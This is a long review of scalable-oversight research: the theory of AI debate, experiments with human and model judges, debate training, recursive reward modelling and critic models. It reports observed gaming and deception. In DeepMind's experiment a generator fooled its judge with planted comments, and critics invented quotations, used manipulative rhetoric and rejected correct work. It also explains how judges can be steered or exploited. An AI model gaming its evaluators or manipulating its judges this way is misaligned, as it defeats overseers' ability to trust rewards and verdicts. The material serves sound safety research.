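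Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support a claim, and lists 66 that do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. If she lists only 50 papers, a single error would reverse her conclusion, and Bob can object to the argument itself. Bob doesn't need to know which statements are false, because a formula gives him the right probability of picking each statement.

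If Alice's answer is wrong, one debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each split, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 1 in 64, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching her. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average, and Bob doesn't have to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

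Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Any reliable protocol of this kind needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ. A better protocol would have to exploit a known pattern in how people judge, or a limit on what Alice can compute.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For example, suppose a computation consists of a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to identify that operation and three to check it. The two results are compatible because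 the 2026 proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error. The main obstacle is therefore finding the right thing for the judge to read, rather than the time the judge spends reading.

All these protocols also need at least one debater to argue honestly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) remove this requirement for computations whose result wouldn't change if a small share of the human judgements did. Guan and colleagues question a single model, then restore it to an earlier saved state before asking about something else, so that it can't tailor its answers to previous questions. In a test that replaced human judgement with an image classifier, the verifier typically needed about 76 judgements, while the largest computation used 67 million.

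### Honest debates with hidden aims

An honest debater can still use a debate to influence what the judge believes about another matter. In an example from Holland and colleagues, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and many truthful arguments would do. She chooses evidence that leads the judge to the correct verdict but also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked about.

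They analysed this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities. If she shifts every probability very slightly, Bob can't successfully challenge any one of them, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information she can pass on grows with the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Bob could challenge a steady drift across many rounds. This catches much smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check, and it doesn't address other ways of steering a judge.

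### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of these theorems assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In training, they have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied debaters who know only a set of rules the judge might be following (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026). They constructed a case in which opposing debaters, each using the strategy with the best guaranteed result, may get half of all questions wrong. In the same case, debaters who cooperated to learn the rule made at most one mistake.

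Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. When a program learns from labelled examples, it can usually get its error rate close to the rate of wrong labels. In debate, on some problems, a perfect judge would allow d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even if the debaters cooperate. These are worst cases and may not resemble real training.

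Lechner and colleagues also think, contrary to the usual view, that AI's advantage over people will come mainly from facts and patterns that people haven't learned, and less from raw computing power. If so, the theorems about computation address the smaller part of the problem, and Barnes and Christiano's doubts about knowledge gained from experience matter more.

### A safety case based on debate

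A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at AISI outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). They argue that debate would achieve *outer alignment*, meaning that the training reward favours what the designers want, if it were combined with guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Irving worked on this sketch and on prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the sketch still has "a lot more holes to fill".

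The table sorts the assumptions by what could settle them. Mathematicians can work on some, but others need experiments with people or trained models.

| Assumption | Concerns | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Important questions have stable arguments, and the honest debater can answer every part | Mathematics | The protocols work when this holds; nobody knows how many real questions qualify |
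| People judge the last small claim correctly | Human judges | The main theorems assume it or allow only random variation; an error that people share would pass through |
| People's careful judgement of every step would add up to the right answer | Human judges | The theorems treat this as the definition of a right answer |
| Training tries enough strategies to find the honest one | Training | The debate theorems show that honesty pays, not that a model will discover this |
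| Training produces a Bob who is good enough to restrain Alice | Training | Li and colleagues give him an explicit strategy, but no theorem shows that a language model would learn it |
| The model stays honest once people use it | Training and use | A good reward during training doesn't guarantee this |

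## 2018 to 2026: debate tried on people and models

The theorems about debate mostly assume a judge who makes no mistakes, or only random ones. Experiments can show how real judges behave and what debaters learn when rewarded for convincing them.

### Six pixels

In 2018, "AI safety via debate" tested debate on small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six of the pixels that made up the digit. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In a debate, two other programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest program won against all nine possible wrong digits on 88.9 percent of the pictures. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2 percent for random pixels and 85.2 percent for debate.

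Much of this success came from making the liar name its digit in advance. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels revealed. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the programs could only reveal pixels with ink on them, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

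Neither program could misreport a pixel. Both were also untrained, and chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. Debaters who use language can misdescribe the evidence, and they have to learn what persuades a judge.

### Stories the judge has not read

Later experiments often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes the usual arrangement. Two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. One defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both can show the judge verified quotes from the story. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a person also judges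 one model's work without hearing from an opponent.

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy did, but that debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that the 2023 team credited its success to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates.

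In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and selected their arguments for persuasiveness. Debate beat consultancy, and its advantage grew with the debaters' skill, though the trend was unclear for the strongest models. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on many kinds of task. Debate's advantage over consultancy was similar on questions about stories but much smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. There, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

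Debate helped most when the judge could not read the passage, the debaters were skilled and the debates were long enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped partly just by finding evidence.

A large gap between debate and consultancy can mean that consultancy misled the judge, rather than that debate worked especially well. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always agreed would be right half the time. Some later studies instead use "open consultancy", in which the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right.

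### What people bring to a debate

People who judge a dispute usually already have opinions about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) grouped judges by whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. The researchers concluded that debate is a promising way to supervise AI on contested subjects.

People's opinions of an AI can also interfere with how they judge its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right. Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half the participants first read its arguments for both answers.

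People were right 55 percent of the time at first and 71 percent after talking to the model, but they would have reached 75 percent by copying its answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

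A method of oversight should therefore do better than simple deference, which becomes harder to beat as models improve. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Some participants may have relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer everything they can.

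Debaters can also exploit a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or anchoring the reader to an early piece of information. On average, the tactics shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study had too few participants to establish the effect of any single tactic.

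Noticing the tactics seemed to help. Participants who identified the manipulative side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, but only about 30 percent identified it. Typical debates may contain weaker tactics, because the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six language models. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so two of the stories may have been easier than the others.

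### When people change their minds and models don't

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that these aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read or took part in an exchange about them, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

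| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The people in the first row started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended not far above it. They also started ten points lower than the people who heard a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. When groups discussed the question after a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent.

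Carro and colleagues also tried eight language models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped two of the five commercial models.

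The models may not be worse judges in general. Most already had the facts, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, which would also explain the earlier results with hidden stories.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

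### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, but none of these experiments did. Anthropic (2023) trained debaters to debate two-choice questions, but Arnesen and colleagues report that this did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find one. Their debater was a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. Only the two debaters had read the story. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in the debater's side gave each speech a score, and training made the higher-scoring speeches more likely.

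The fully trained model won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 percent before this training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters to improve it. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge could read. These figures are averages over all stages of training.

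| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Letting the debaters refute each other, which is central to the case for debate, added at most two points. The judge did just as well with single-turn debates, where neither side could reply.

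Competition seemed to affect what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over much better than the consultants' to GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training, apparently because the consultants had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

### Can a critic improve the reward?

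During training, a judge has to decide whether a model's answer deserves a reward. "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" (May 2026) tested this step without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither role required the strong model to defend a position it considered false, and the judge could see the whole problem.

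The table compares debate with open consultancy. The score is *macro-F1*, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
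| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The prompt also mattered, since a simpler one cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

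Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. In training, that error is more harmful than rejecting correct solutions because it rewards the model for bad work. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less work.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, reports the strongest evidence so far for debate as a training method. RLAIF works like RLHF, but an AI model supplies the judgements. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the test problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that and soon overtook it.

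Each debate had four steps:

1. The generator, called Alice, reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

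One model argued both sides of the debate and learned from both, while the judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and, in a separate run, to test how well training with perfect rewards would work.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

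Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and perfect rewards. The team calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference appeared after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, her accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak, which matters because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

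The team measured the judge's reliability by the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones is right 90 percent of the time and has a coefficient of 0.73. If Alice then learns to win approval for 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, the judge is still right 79 percent of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.34. In DeepMind's experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

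### The critic also learns to cheat

These gains depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and fooled the judge into rejecting good solutions, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team concluded that debate training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a 150-word limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error.

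Even with limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. In some runs he was told to confirm correct solutions and mention only serious flaws, but he earned reward only by turning the judge against Alice. Late in training he quibbled over ambiguous wording and rarely conceded. The team's own account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. Bob learned this manipulative rhetoric from the reward, whereas Liu and colleagues had instructed their debaters to use it.

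The team answers that Bob's honesty hardly matters, because developers would keep only Alice's first response from the debate. They compare Bob to a zealous lawyer who looks for every weakness in a case. The 2018 proposal had a broader aim, that both debaters would find honesty the best strategy.

A second experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge. The extra turn had made no difference with the stronger judge.

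The researchers also rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob improved at this only slowly, although another test showed that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

### A less favourable result

Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. Their proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of their two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than rewarding it for correct answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, debate had no clear advantage.

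The judge became less reliable in both cases. It increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. Training compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem, so the proposer could learn even when the judge rejected nearly everything, as long as better attempts got slightly higher rewards.

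DeepMind's team attributes part of the difference to the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier ones, most of which Qwen3-30B could already solve, and the team thinks this led them to restrict the model's private reasoning. DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because DeepMind's critic also took over when its critiques had no word limit. Nobody has yet varied the problems, the models and the limits separately. Wells and colleagues' published results also come from a single training run per condition.

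Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's assessment alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. But DeepMind found in early tests that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia's method can only select from what a model already writes, so the proposer can't learn new tricks that a fixed critic would miss.

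### How far debate has been realised

By late 2026 debate had become a working training method in the laboratory. There is good evidence that it reduces reward hacking in mathematics, where researchers could measure the damage from reward hacking and adjust the rules until the debate was balanced. The evidence is much weaker for the tasks that motivated the proposal, such as judging open-ended research or a transport plan. Without correct answers to check against, developers would find it hard to tell whether a critic was exposing errors or only sounding confident.

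| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ran the protocol as specified | Partly | DeepMind's agents competed for a judge's verdict, but one always had to attack, and they did not narrow a dispute down step by step |
| It trained a model | Yes | Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and DeepMind all trained debaters on a judge's verdicts |
| It helped where the judge alone fails | Yes, in some settings | Debate helped judges who had not read a story, people with false beliefs and a judge whom Alice had learned to fool |
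| Developers use it in production | Not shown | DeepMind presents its work as early research and plans to try less clear-cut tasks next |
| Its errors don't grow | Not tested | Each training run used a fixed judge; no experiment made a debate-trained model the judge of its successor |

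## 2021 to 2026: recursive reward modelling and amplification in practice

Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification are harder to test than debate, because in both, each trained system helps to train the next. Researchers have mostly built single steps of this process. The project that came closest to the whole process, with people as the judges, appeared in 2021.

### Summaries of summaries

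Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that were on average more than 100,000 words long. Leike and Christiano, who had each led one of the 2018 proposals, managed the team at OpenAI. Nobody can judge a summary of a whole novel without first reading the novel, so the team built the summary in stages:

1. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
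2. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.
3. At each stage, workers compare two summaries of the same text and pick the better one. They see only what the model saw, which above the lowest stage means earlier summaries and not the book.
4. The team uses these choices to train the summariser by RLHF.

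The lower-level summaries act as the assistant, letting a worker judge a summary of several chapters in minutes. The team estimated that collecting data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and many read like lists of events.

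Splitting the text caused some of the faults. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage as input and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A worker at the next stage would read about the proposal and have no way of knowing that it was wrong. Splitting can also lose a theme that builds through many small details, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

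Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of both 2018 proposals. It is amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and it is recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the evaluator.

### Critics that help people find faults

An assistant can also point out flaws directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on critiques people wrote of short summaries. Workers then looked for flaws in new summaries, alone or with up to eight suggestions from the model. They found about 50 percent more flaws with the suggestions.

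To check whether workers were simply accepting bad suggestions, the team asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Help raised the share of planted flaws that workers found from 27 percent to 45 percent, though they still missed more than half. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed, at 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it.

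Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. But models could often classify an answer as flawed without writing a critique that showed a person why, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. This is a problem for recursive reward modelling, because the person who supplies the reward won't learn of a flaw that the assistant detects but doesn't explain.

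In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what they had done, so the team knew of at least one fault in each program. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used these rankings to train the critic by RLHF. This procedure matches the one Leike and colleagues had specified for the first agent in their chain.

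CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

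The team also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one worker had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, workers who read the critique judged that 24 percent of the answers deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second worker gave such low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

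McAleese and colleagues call their method only the first step of recursive reward modelling. The next step would be to train one code-writing model on judgements made with the critic's help and another on judgements made without it, then see which writes better code. They considered this too expensive. They assumed that finding more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

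### People and models together

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a test in which non-specialists use a model to do specialists' work. Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version with multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that they left unchanged. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories that took 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

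| Questions | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model | Experts, published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| Stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

Each row covers only four people, because the researchers left out one participant per task who had done far better alone than the others. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem would not have those answers. Even with this feedback, when the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

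Later evidence is less encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a model did worse than if they had copied its answers. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person usually lowered its performance. If the same holds for judging answers, developers will have a practical reason to remove people from the process as models improve.

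### When a model takes the judge's place

Anthropic had already replaced many human judgements in 2022 with Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF. People write a list of principles. A model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and is then trained to produce the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. In the original work, AI comparisons covered harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

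Here people supply the principles, and a model criticises and judges another model's answers. This resembles recursive reward modelling, except that there the criticism helps a person to judge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the method requires a judge model that is already reliably aligned. Otherwise the judge may pass on hidden biases, or a stronger model may learn to exploit it. Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment later showed such exploitation when the judge had no critic to help it.

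*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, as of May 2026, developers relied heavily on labels from human experts, ratings from models, or both to reward tasks such as creative writing or designing experiments. Human labels are expensive and usually arrive too late to cover the model's latest behaviour, while models' ratings can be unreliable and easy to exploit. Some developers therefore ask experts to write *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a model applies to each answer.

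Rubrics keep one part of the 2018 plan, the division of an evaluation into simpler checks. They also share one of its weaknesses, since nothing discourages copying from other books if the rubric for a novel doesn't mention it. The expert who wrote the rubric doesn't normally see the results of the checks before the model gets its reward.

Other reward models judge a solution step by step. People once had to supply the labels, and one widely used collection needed 800,000 of them to cover 12,000 mathematics problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) instead had one model check every step of a solution 16 times and used the majority verdict as the label. A smaller model then learned to produce such checks without human labels or an answer key.

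They trained two versions of this verifier and used each to reward a model learning mathematics. The first column shows how well each verifier found errors in solutions, and the second shows the trained model's average accuracy on six tests.

| Source of the reward | Score for finding errors | Accuracy of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that gives only verdicts | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Verifier that writes out its reasoning | 65.7 | 47.4% |
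| Automatic check of the final answer | – | 43.9% |

The verifier that wrote out its reasoning was slightly worse at finding errors but supplied a better reward. This is a reason to be cautious about the assumption behind CriticGPT that catching more errors will make the trained model better.

In *weak-to-strong* training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that the strong model can outperform the weaker one. This might reduce the harm from a poor judge without improving the judge itself.

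| Method | Who or what judges | Missing part of recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, including Constitutional AI | A model, sometimes following written principles | The model replaces the person instead of helping them |
| Rubrics | A model applying experts' criteria | The experts don't use the results to reach a verdict of their own |
| Step-by-step verifiers and reward models that write out reasoning | A trained model | A person could read the reasoning, but training doesn't require it |
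| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model, standing in for a person | The judge gets no help |
| Automatic checks | A program | There is no judging problem to solve, so the method covers only tasks with checkable results |

None of this establishes that any company has used recursive reward modelling or debate to train a released system. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's data, but McAleese and colleagues don't report training a new ChatGPT on the corrected ratings. Companies may use such methods without announcing it, and outsiders probably wouldn't see an internal tool that helps workers rate answers.

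### Splitting questions and delegating work

Researchers have tested the parts of iterated amplification separately, with mixed results.

The methods for splitting tasks have remained simple. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues used a program to divide artificial puzzles. Wu and colleagues mention two later projects that split ordinary questions only once. Their own program cut up books without regard to content, and they consider it an open question how many natural tasks can be divided well.

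Training a model to imitate the person who asks the subquestions is also largely untested. Recchia and colleagues tried a small version without any training. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation in which a participant had questioned it, and told it to use the same strategy on new questions. GPT-3.5 normally answered 75 percent of these correctly. The best of the 192 participants' conversations raised this to 84.9 percent, though some of that gain may be luck, since it was the highest of so many results.

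There is better evidence that several copies of a model can teach a single copy. In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues used a model to do the checking and then trained the same model as a verifier. It scored 61.8 for finding errors when trained on single checks, and 65.1 when trained on the majority verdict of 16 checks. This supports the assumption that a group of copies provides useful information that one copy doesn't reliably produce. However, the copies voted on the same question instead of dividing it, no person coordinated them, and the experiment covered only one round.

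Today's teams of AI agents look more like the 2018 diagrams. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which an "orchestrator" assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their results. A person sets the overall goal and checks in much less often than the agents act.

Such a team lacks the step that makes amplification *iterated*, in which a new model learns from the team's answers and then supplies the helpers for a stronger team. Developers could add this step, but there would still be no person dividing the questions and weighing the answers. In the 2018 proposal, the agent was meant to learn human values from how a person made those choices. If a model makes them instead, training passes on the model's priorities.

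### Do errors grow from level to level?

The book summaries are the most direct evidence because the team trained a real system at several levels. Workers rated whole-book summaries much lower than the individual steps, and Wu and colleagues concluded that errors compound from one level to the next. Training at the higher levels didn't solve this. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was worse than the one before it. One difficulty was that each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so at higher levels the model kept receiving texts unlike those it had been trained on.

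Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, studied levels of judgement without training a model. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, then gives their own answer. A second-level critic reads two of these critiques and does the same, and so on. The table shows how often people at each level chose the right answer.

| Whose work people judged | No critique | First level | Second level | Third level |
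|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Other people's, English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| A small model's, harder mathematics | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| A larger model's, harder mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| A small model's, harder English reading | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

When people judged other people, every level improved accuracy. But a third-level verdict draws on seven pieces of work, and in mathematics a simple vote among seven unaided answers reached 85.9 percent. The levels themselves therefore account for only about 8 of the 27 points gained.

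When people judged a model's work, accuracy fell slightly at the third level in all three cases. The drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they could be due to chance. But people also contributed less at that level. They were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the AI critiques they were reading at the second level, and −1 to 4 points more accurate at the third.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how a longer chain of oversight might behave. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, so the chain succeeds only if every level does. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91 percent of the time.

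Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, because the task favours overseers, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If skill at the task rises point for point with general ability on both sides, their formulas give these results:

| Levels | Gap in ability at each level | Chance that each level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
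|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
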